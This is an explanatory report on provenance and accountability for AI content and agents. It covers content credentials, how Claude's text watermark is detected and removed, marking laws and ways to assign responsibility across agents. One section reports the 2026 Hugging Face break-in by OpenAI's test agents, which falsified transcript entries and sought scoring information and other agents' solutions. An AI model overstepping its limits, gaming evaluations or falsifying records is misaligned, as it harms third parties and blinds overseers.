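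*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, finds that the specifications guarantee only that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to most of the file. The check on the file doesn't cover an "exclusion range" that the hash leaves out. Some exclusion is necessary if the credential is stored inside the file, because a file can't contain a hash of itself. But the study argues that the check should also catch changes to other metadata, and it criticizes advocates for sometimes overstating what the standard delivers.

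*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the scene is real and can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A camera would correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident, just as the payroll figure could be wrong despite a valid signature.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Sometimes the signed statement is false. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA support to its Z6III camera as part of a service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days, a user known as Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on an image it had not captured.

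Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces an email from Nikon to registered customers. In it, Nikon said that it had confirmed a technical issue with the provenance function on 4 September, had suspended the service, and would stop issuing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon also confirmed it would revoke every certificate already issued.

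The cryptography had worked, in that the signature came from a Nikon camera and the file had not changed since, but the claim about where the image came from was false. After Nikon revoked the certificates, cameras with the feature already installed kept signing images until they next connected to Nikon's online service, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Online checking tools still accepted these images because the standard procedure at the time didn't test whether a camera's certificate had been revoked. Nikon revoked every certificate, so honest photographers lost theirs too.

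Accountability worked fairly well in this case. The certificates named a company, so customers and the photography press could question it, and it had to explain itself and withdraw a product feature. But the certificates would not have helped anyone find a person who had used the fault to pass off a fake.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text has nowhere to store a signed record, so AI companies hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word could equally be "overcast" or "grey", and a model normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key and the preceding few words.

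A simplified version with one round of selection works like this:

1. The key and the preceding words give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, each with probability ½.
2. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its usual probabilities. They may turn out to be the same word.
3. It writes the candidate with the higher score, or either one if they tie.
4. Later, a detector that has the key recalculates the score of each word in a text and counts the 1s.

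The key gives each candidate word a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the model picks a word scored 1 when it can. Someone who writes without the key will use a word scored 1 about half the time. When the model has two different candidates, the probability that at least one scores 1 is ¾. When the two candidates are identical, it is ½. If the candidates differ at 60% of positions, the share of 1s is 0.6·0.75 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.65. The key favours "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so neither word becomes more common over many sentences.

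The gap between 50% and 65% is hard to see in a short text and obvious in a long one:

| Length of text | Average number of 1s with the watermark | Standard deviations above the human average | Chance that a human text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 words | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 words | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

Whoever runs the detector has to choose a cutoff. Suppose a university checks 10,000 answers of 200 words each, and a watermarked model wrote 500 of them. If the university flags every answer in which at least 115 words score a one, it catches about 495 of the 500. It also flags about 2% of the human answers, which is about 190 students, or 28% of everyone flagged. With a cutoff of 130, it would probably flag no human answers but would miss nearly half of the AI answers. Longer texts ease this trade-off. The calculation treats each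 word as independent, which isn't quite right for texts that repeat the same phrases.

The watermark works only where the model could have chosen different words. After "2 + 2 =", both candidates will be "4", so the choice between them gives the detector no evidence. In the letter refusing the benefits claim, the sentences around the figure might carry a watermark, but "£9,000" would not, because the model copied it from the payroll record and had no real alternative.

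### What a mark supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid content credential | The holder of a certified key made these statements about this file | Whether the statements are true |
| A text watermark | A model with this key probably chose many of the words | Who used the model, whose ideas they are and whether they are true |
| No mark | Very little | Almost everything |

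A watermark can mislead readers about authorship even when the detector is right. If the claimant wrote her appeal in Polish and had Claude translate it, Claude would have chosen every English word, so the appeal would carry a full watermark although the facts and arguments were hers. If Claude only proofread it lightly, it might change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

Marks are also easy to lose. C2PA's security document says that the standard offers no protection against removing a manifest, and a screenshot is enough to remove one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other innocent reasons for a missing mark, including paraphrase, translation, a short passage or an unsupported file type. A missing mark can still be evidence in special circumstances. If a supplier swore that a 2,000-word report came unedited from a model that watermarks its text, failing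 to detect a watermark would be a reason to doubt the supplier.

Companies can combine watermarks and signed labels so that the provenance information is harder to lose. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that OpenAI adds both C2PA manifests and SynthID watermarks to supported outputs. A watermark in an image can survive a screenshot and help a checker find a fuller record stored elsewhere. Both marks are evidence of how somebody made the file, but a checker still needs to confirm the pictured event and the caption separately.

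### What the law requires

The central rule in Europe is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It covers audio, images, video and text, but not standard editing assistance. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

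| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early August 2026 | Article 50 applies in the EU from 2 August, and California's law takes effect at about the same time |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2) also applies to systems that were on the EU market before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms in California must let users view provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the EU code must make their detection tools work together |
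| 2028 | California's requirements extend to new cameras and phones |

The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. On 2 December, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, described enforcement as only partly ready. Poland had opened what the report calls the first fully established national enforcement office on 28 October, with powers to inspect and fine companies, but the EU's common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished.

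In the meantime, most large providers are following a voluntary code, the European Commission's June 2026 *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the main commitments are to sign and timestamp metadata stating whether AI generated the content, to add an imperceptible watermark, and to avoid removing marks from files that users give the providers' systems. Freshfields, a law firm, adds that free-form text needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Neither the EU nor California names C2PA, but AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that many companies will use it to comply with both laws.

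According to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, Article 50 requires providers to make it possible to tell that content is artificial, but not to keep a full record of its origin and changes. A mark that nobody can detect isn't enough. Source code and messages that only machines read are exempt.

California requires more detail but covers only images, video and audio. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that the hidden data must include the date and the system that made the content. The statute, Senate Bill 942, also lists the provider's name and a unique identifier.

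Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it cannot reliably limit the watermark to one region. By early December 2026, its list of supported models ran from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3, which came out in 2024. For six of the older models, the watermark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for its content credentials, but the text detector is open only to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and civil society groups, and to some business customers. Anthropic considers this restriction consistent with the code and plans to widen access. Under the Commission's guidelines, means of detection must be available to people who may be exposed to the content. For now, the claimant would have to ask one of those organisations to check her refusal letter.

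### Do people see the marks, and what do they conclude?

People can't learn anything from a credential if the site where they see the file has deleted it. Darapaneni and colleagues say that most ways of uploading a file strip credentials, and tests by journalists suggest that platforms rarely show users the information credentials contain. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* (2025), *The Washington Post* used a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried content credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few viewers would look. For *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025), the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that only about 30% were labeled.

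Both tests predate the new laws, so current figures may be better. But Article 50(2) applies to companies that provide AI systems, not to social networks that only host other people's files. California's requirement for platforms, which starts in January, addresses the journalists' findings more directly.

Even when readers see a label, they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of the label "false". People assumed that an AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

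Labels may also change what people think of unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed people false headlines, some with a fact-checker's warning. People rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did, presumably because they assumed somebody had checked them. The effect disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" mark. The warnings were about falsehood, so the result may not apply to AI labels. If it does, a law that gets most AI images labeled would make the unlabeled ones more convincing, including those from people who evade the law.

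Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to content credentials in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 participants social media posts with details of each picture's origin and edits. The details often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially composites, as the standard's designers hope. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures. People could react the same way to honest pictures from a photographer whose Nikon certificate had been revoked.

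In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but the label didn't change how much the arguments persuaded them. That seems reasonable if the arguments were good, since their quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. Overall, the experiments suggest that people treat a statement about origin as a fairly weak hint about truth, sometimes when they shouldn't.

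### The film-maker's name

Signing footage is sometimes riskiest for the people who most need others to believe it. WITNESS, a human rights group that supports provenance tools, warned in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026) that credentials can expose them. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of the report's seven scenarios at length.

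A documentary film-maker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software attaches these details to every file she exports. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad. She intends to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name because she doesn't know to check for it.

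WITNESS also worries that a state could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. The standard would need no changes to support this. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how commercial and government identity systems can already connect to it. Viewers may also be at risk, because checking a credential online can leave a record of who looked at what.

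C2PA's specification no longer defines how to express a person's identity, and leaves this to separate specifications that the creator of a credential can choose. It lets people redact assertions, but the manifest must then disclose that something is missing. C2PA *Harms Modelling* describes how C2PA's taskforce on harms specifically considered citizen journalists and human rights defenders. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* argues that restoring trust online requires letting creators prove who they are and letting audiences judge those claims.

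These answers address the charge that the standard forces people to identify themselves, but they don't help the film-maker, whose software already let her leave her name out. Her problem was the default setting, which is up to the companies that build C2PA into their products and the authorities that regulate them. The EU code already encourages providers to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata and to store any that is necessary separately from the AI label. California forbids AI providers' public detection tools to display personal provenance data. Both measures are for AI providers, though, so they don't help the film-maker, who never used AI.

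### The tool, the company or the person?

A mark that names a tool helps people seeking accountability only if it leads them to someone who can answer for the content, and the right person or organization varies.

If the office used Claude to write the letter refusing the claim, a watermark in it would point to Anthropic, which didn't decide the claim. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't identify any user or organisation and has no bearing on who is legally responsible for a text. The claimant already knows from the letterhead which office to challenge. A credential signed by the office would help her more, because the office could not later deny having sent the letter and a fraudster could not easily forge the signature.

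The name of the tool is more useful when an anonymous account posts a fake video of a politician. It identifies a company that can answer for its own conduct, such as whether it marked the video and tried to prevent this kind of use. The person who set out to deceive voters is still unknown. California's unique identifier might let the company match the file to an account, if it keeps the necessary records and a court can order it to produce them. It seems sensible to let the public learn which company to question, but to let only a forum with legal safeguards learn the user's name.

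Labels on news photographs and footage often don't need to identify the tool or the person that made them. Canon (2026) now offers news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks the history of pictures from its cameras. If a newspaper signs the published version, readers know which editor to complain to, and the photographer can stay anonymous. Newspapers have long handled confidential sources this way.

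EU law contains a similar exchange. Article 50(4) normally requires anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest to disclose this. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, the duty doesn't apply if a human has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Legislators evidently thought readers didn't need the label if there was a responsible publisher. For AI agents that deal with people directly, the Commission goes further in its guidelines and calls for disclosure of whom the agent acts for, citing accountability for the consequences. Under the same guidelines, marks on AI-generated content only have to show that it is artificial and need not identify anyone.

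An organisation's signature could also protect the film-maker, provided that she knows about the metadata or the organisation notices it. The press freedom group could store her original file safely and publish the clip without her name, under its own signature. Viewers could no longer check her credential, so they would have to trust the group about where the clip came from, but they would have someone to hold responsible if the clip turned out to be false.

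## Can records assign responsibility when many agents and companies are involved?

A signature works well when one organisation is responsible for the content. But AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often combine software from several companies. Suppose the benefits office buys two agents from different suppliers. The lookup agent finds a claimant's earnings, and the rules agent compares them with the £2,000 limit and writes the letter. If a claimant who earned £900 is refused, each supplier can blame the other's agent, and the office will check the log.

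### What an agent log holds

A thorough log contains the prompts each agent received, the tools it called and their results, the messages between agents, each agent's permissions, and the versions of the models and tools. W3C's PROV model of entities, activities and agents can represent most of this:

| PROV term | Entries in the benefits office's log |
|---|---|
| Entity | The claim, each prompt, the earnings figure, the message that passed it on, the letter |
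| Activity | Each run of a model, the payroll lookup, the sending of the letter |
| Agent | The lookup agent, the rules agent, their suppliers, the office |

Versions and permissions can be attributes of these items. Relations connect the items by recording that the lookup used the claimant's details and generated the earnings figure, and that the letter derives from that figure. The log must also link each program to the company it acts for.

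The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) keeps PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation, but points out that the standard can't directly express that one item supports or contradicts another. A log could contain a payslip for £900 and a lookup result of £9,000 without marking the conflict, and someone would have to compare their contents to notice it.

Working systems already keep such logs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover prompts, responses and decisions, so that an engineer can follow an error from one agent's output into another's input. The researchers' open-source software records this information in near real time, and they tested it on a workflow that spanned local devices, cloud servers and supercomputers. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a similar design, which holds log messages in memory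 and sends them on separately to avoid slowing the main computation. Other programs convert the messages to a common format based on PROV and store them in a database.

Both systems serve scientific computing, where collaborators have good reason to share a log. Rival suppliers may keep separate logs and disclose only what suits them.

### The case for explicit provenance

Hu and colleagues make the strongest case that responsibility depends on provenance records. Companies usually test components one at a time, but components that pass safety reviews individually can still cause harm together. Nobody designed the combination, so each party can blame another. Companies also have little market incentive to test combinations, because whoever does the testing bears the cost while everyone benefits.

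They conclude that a responsible system needs provenance with three properties. It must measure how much each party contributed, let others trace that measurement to verified records, and be available early enough for someone to intervene. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ]

Here *p* is the party, *ω* is the harm and *τ* is the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. *τ*₋ₚ is the same trajectory with the party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised and everything else held fixed as far as that makes sense. If the lookup agent reports £9,000 and the rules agent works properly, refusal is certain. With the correct figure, the claimant would have passed the income test, so the lookup supplier's κ is 1 − 0 = 1.

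On this account, a party is responsible for a harm only if it caused the harm and a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen it. Because this standard is objective, a company can't escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation or skipping safety tests.

A party's share of responsibility, *ρ*, then follows three rules:

- Among parties that could have foreseen the harm, shares are proportional to κ. Other parties get 0.
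- All the shares, including a residual share for institutions, add up to 1.
- A party with a positive κ that could have foreseen the harm always gets a share above 0.

The remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring, incident response or compensation, but failed to. This is meant to ensure that someone is always responsible for a harm, however complex the case.

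However, the rules don't determine the size of the residual. If two companies have κ values of 0.3 and 0.1, and both could have foreseen the harm, shares of 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.6 for institutions satisfy every rule, but so do shares of 0.75 and 0.25 with nothing for institutions. And if no institution had the authority or capacity to act, the definition doesn't specify who bears the residual.

Hu and colleagues also divide each share among dimensions such as law, standards and professional practice, using weights that people choose for each setting. They answer the objection that communities will disagree about the weights by arguing that writing the weights down exposes the disagreement and lets people contest it.

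### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" because nobody observes it directly. Their preliminary experiments test whether a program can detect trouble from a log while an agent is still working. They used four benchmarks, including WebArena, which tests web navigation, and TAU2Bench, which tests customer service. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each logged step into a standard record of the observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status.
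2. Train a monitor to reduce these records to a small set of event types.
3. After every step, have the monitor estimate the risk of imminent failure. The correct label is "yes" if the run fails and fewer than a fixed number of steps remain.
4. Compare how well the monitor ranks the partial logs with random scoring, and with a language model that reads them without special training.

The trained monitors beat both by a substantial margin. One version sorts partial logs into states that people can interpret, each with its own risk:

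| Benchmark | State | Partial logs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Early return to the homepage | 544 | 0.857 |
| WebArena | Repeated clicking | 595 | 0.518 |
| WebArena | Badly aimed search | 643 | 0.510 |
| WebArena | Switch to an outside search engine | 276 | 0.434 |
| WebArena | Search suited to the task | 90 | 0.038 |
| TAU2Bench | Repeated lookups in mid-conversation | 3,949 | 0.357 |
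| TAU2Bench | Greeting and identity check | 16,754 | 0.031 |

These results support the claim that logs can give early warning, but they are weak evidence that anyone can compute responsibility from logs. The labels mark failed tasks, which may harm nobody. The experiments also did not rerun the task with a party's decisions removed, as κ requires. An agent may search badly because it is already lost, in which case the bad search predicts the failure without causing it.

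Hu and colleagues blame the developer of the search skill for the badly aimed search, because it didn't set limits, and the platform operator for the outside search, because it didn't enforce them. The risk scores don't support blaming these two rather than, say, the company that trained the model.

### When either fault is enough

The formula has a more basic problem when two parties are at fault and either fault alone would have caused the harm. Suppose the lookup agent reports £9,000 instead of £900, and the rules agent uses an old limit of £500 instead of £2,000:

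| Lookup agent reports | Rules agent's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £9,000 (wrong) | £500 (wrong) | Refused |
| £900 (right) | £500 (wrong) | Refused |
| £9,000 (wrong) | £2,000 (right) | Refused |
| £900 (right) | £2,000 (right) | Passes the income test |

The first row shows what happened. Correcting only the lookup agent still leads to a refusal, so its supplier has κ = 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of the rules agent's supplier. Both suppliers therefore have a share of 0, even if both knew about their faults, and all the responsibility goes to institutions. The rule against evasion doesn't help, since it only stops parties with a positive κ from escaping responsibility. Worse, the lookup supplier's κ would have been 1 if the rules agent's supplier had done its job properly.

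The opposite happens when the harm requires both faults. If the lookup agent reports £1,500 and the rules agent's limit is £1,000, the claim fails, but correcting either error would prevent the failure. Each supplier then has κ = 1.

Lawyers know this difficulty from the "but-for" test, which asks whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) explains the standard reply, which he developed with Judea Pearl. In his example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Neither passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it. Like the looser test for database rows, the Halpern–Pearl definition lets us change some other facts, within limits, before asking the but-for question. If we remove the lightning, the fire depends on the match, so the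 match is a cause. The lightning is a cause by the same reasoning.

Once the rules agent's limit is corrected, the outcome of the refused claim depends on whether the lookup agent reports £9,000 or £900, so the lookup agent's error is a cause of the refusal. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this into a score of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of other facts that have to change first. Database researchers use the same score for rows. Here one other fact has to change, so each supplier scores ½.

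A later version of the definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), treats the match and the lightning as parts of a single joint cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates that each part still scores ½ under this version.

Another common method, the Shapley value, introduces the faults in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. If either fault alone is enough, the first one introduced causes the whole change. If both are needed, the second one does. Each fault comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each averages ½ in both cases.

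| Measure | Either fault is enough | Both faults are needed |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 each | 1 each |
| Chockler–Halpern responsibility | ½ each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Hu and colleagues could replace κ with either of the other measures and keep the rest of their argument. The change would even strengthen their case for detailed records, because an investigator needs to know about both faults.

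Logs are also useful when one fault takes effect before another can. Suppose a fraud check wrongly rejects the claim and ends the process before the income check, which would also have wrongly rejected it. In Halpern's version, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If a model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the two throws can't be distinguished. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw can be identified as the cause. In the benefits case, the log would supply the missing fact that the income check never ran.

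### Choosing the counterfactual

To calculate any of these measures, someone has to decide what would have happened instead. Suppose only the lookup agent is at fault, and that it makes this kind of error 90% of the time. Its supplier's κ depends on what replaces the agent's decision:

| Replacement | Chance of refusal | κ |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figure | 0 | 1 |
| The output of a typical rival, which is wrong 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 |
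| Another attempt by the same agent | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No figure, when the office refuses incomplete claims | 1 | 0 |

Hu and colleagues ask for a replacement that preserves the party's role, which probably excludes the last row. The replacement could still be either perfect or ordinarily competent, and a log of what happened can't determine which to use.

The third row resembles *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which reruns a step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This gives better evidence of a step's effect than reading the log does, and the method recovered known causes in synthetic tests. But it is better at finding an unlucky step than a consistently bad agent, because a bad agent would probably make the same mistake when rerun.

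*Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which an ideal action would have prevented the failure. A language model estimates which step that was by reading the log, without replacing the action to test the result. The paper notes that people who label such failures by hand often disagree.

Some disagreements are about duties. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, both contributed to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating failures, attributes this kind of failure to the checker because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. That convention is sensible for engineers deciding what to repair, but a court might prefer to hold the first agent's supplier liable, or both suppliers.

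*AUDITA* (2026) includes duties in the calculation. It asks whether an agent had a duty, breached it and thereby caused the harm. The researchers planted faults in a group of agents solving school mathematics problems and compared several methods with a version of the Chockler–Halpern score that takes duties into account:

| Method | Average error in responsibility |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
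| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| AUDITA with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |

AUDITA has an advantage in this comparison because it defines responsibility in much the same way as the standard it is scored against. The version in the table can also use the correct answer to decide whether an agent breached its duty, but a benefits office would not have that answer. The duties themselves must be defined outside the log. For example, an agent that accurately copies a false £9,000 from the payroll table has breached no duty if its only job was to copy.

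Halpern accepts that his definition can't determine which causal model is right. He considers this a feature because it focuses debate on how best to represent the world. The model may also have to include norms. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, the law treats Anne's act as a cause of the fire. If Bob drops the cigarette maliciously, the law no longer does, even though a perfect record of the spill and the cigarette would be the same in both cases.

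### What a company should have foreseen

Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge separately by defining blame as the responsibility a party should have expected to have, given what it knew. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The shooter with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

Suppose the lookup supplier knew that its agent would misreport the claimant's earnings, and thought there was a 10% chance that the rules agent's limit was wrong too. Its responsibility would be 1 if the limit was right and ½ if the limit was wrong, so its blame would be 0.9·1 + 0.1·½ = 0.95. That seems a fairer measure of its conduct than a κ of 0.

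But Halpern notes that legal responsibility may depend more on what a party should have known than on what it did know. A log can show that a supplier received a bug report on Monday and kept its agent running until Friday, but not whether a reasonable supplier would have stopped it on Tuesday. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that decisions about foreseeability, authority and obligation require human judgement, and want people to make and document them before a system goes into use. A judge could then start from those documented decisions, although a company that writes its own list of foreseeable harms has a reason to keep it short.

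### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. This supports Hu and colleagues' demand for provenance that allows intervention, since transcripts can help stop an attack only if someone checks them in time.

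OpenAI reconstructed the events itself and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. It also invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries that the agents had left in a shared cache. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct a good deal:

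| Subject | What the records supported | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 700 agents took part; some 95% ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few ran on other models |
| Timing | The order of the main events, often to within an hour or so | Exact times, which the researchers had to estimate for individual actions |
| Coverage | A little over 90% of the agents' activity in the shared cache | The missing pieces, and some communication elsewhere |
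| Integrity | At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified | Whether subtler falsifications escaped notice |
| Motive | About 60% of a sample mainly wanted information about how the test was scored, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts | Whether these labels are right |

The findings about motives are especially doubtful. The sample was 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most showed signs of both motives. An AI system labeled the motives from the agents' written reasoning, which can omit what influenced a model, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

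The investigators also relied on AI for much of the other analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, although they found no specific case of lying. They say they couldn't have done an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI.

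The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the records. They began with about 285 transcripts. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to address gaps they had noted, and gave them a more comprehensive set. They revised their report substantially as a result. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that any redactions important to their conclusions were disclosed. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which matters more for deciding whether the company was at fault.

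Here it is easier to attribute responsibility to a company than to individual agents. Removing any one of the 700 agents would probably have changed little, so most of them have a κ near 0. But OpenAI ran them all, and the attack would not have happened without its decisions, so its κ is close to 1. If 700 companies had each run one agent, hardly any of them would have counted as responsible under the formula. The Chockler–Halpern score would do only slightly better. If any 100 of the agents would have been enough for the attack, one would have to remove 600 others before a given agent mattered, so each would score 1/601.

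OpenAI's causal role does not settle what it should have foreseen, a question now before a court. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky. The state had been investigating since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

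The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about every incident it knew of. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

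Some of the evidence on foreseeability is already public. Wijk and colleagues report that agents' activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system on 4 July, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI told them it paused a number of evaluations, fixed a vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack followed within days. OpenAI could cite the pause as evidence of reasonable care, and California could cite it as evidence that the company had been warned.

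## When does a record lead to correction, liability or redress?

California's case against OpenAI is still before the court. In other disputes that have gone further, similar records helped one group of people win compensation and helped convict another group who had done nothing wrong.

### What records are for

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll proposes traceability as a practical way to make computer systems accountable. For Kroll, tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people built it and why. The records therefore have to connect the system's mechanical steps to the human decisions behind them.

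A derivation record links the refused benefits claim to the payroll row. Kroll's principle would also call for a record of who decided to accept employers' figures without asking the claimant, and why. A tribunal could then question that person even though every computation was correct. Ojewale and colleagues cite similar work by Mökander and others, who want auditors to treat records of who approved a system, and which risks they waived, as evidence in its own right.

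*Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) doesn't claim that records are enough, and one of its examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996. Investigators found that the software had tried to put a number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed for the same reason. Despite this exact diagnosis, no individual or team had to answer for the loss of about $370 million. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the fault, but each had looked only at their own part of the project. The European Space Agency was liable for the cost and changed its engineering practices.

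Kroll argues that records support accountability only if someone with authority reviews them and attaches consequences to the findings. The records must also be accurate and unaltered, and the reviewer must be able to confirm this.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are more sceptical. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they criticise the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They set out ten limits of the transparency ideal and ask whether opening a "black box" would ever be enough.

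Kroll's example of a computerised lottery supports their doubts. The rules are simple, and the operator can publish all of the code. But the operator could also run the program millions of times in private and announce the draw it likes best. Reading the code wouldn't show whether the draw was honest, and even someone who knew it was rigged would need the power to cancel it. *Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable unless disclosure has a critical audience.

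Kroll agrees with Ananny and Crawford that transparency is insufficient, and calls it an instrument for achieving accountability. He would work out what an overseer needs to know and design the records to match, whereas Ananny and Crawford's argument is a reason to ask first whether anyone who sees the records can act on them.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) identifies a gap that better records can't close. One technical definition of traceability is the degree to which each part of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". A log can contain that reason without showing whether it is a good one.

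### The authors' suit against Anthropic

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. According to the court's *Order on Fair Use*, an Anthropic employee downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021, knowing they were pirated. In July 2022, the company downloaded at least two million more from a second collection, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It also bought and scanned printed books.

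Judge William Alsup ruled on these activities separately in June 2025. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, reproduces his summary:

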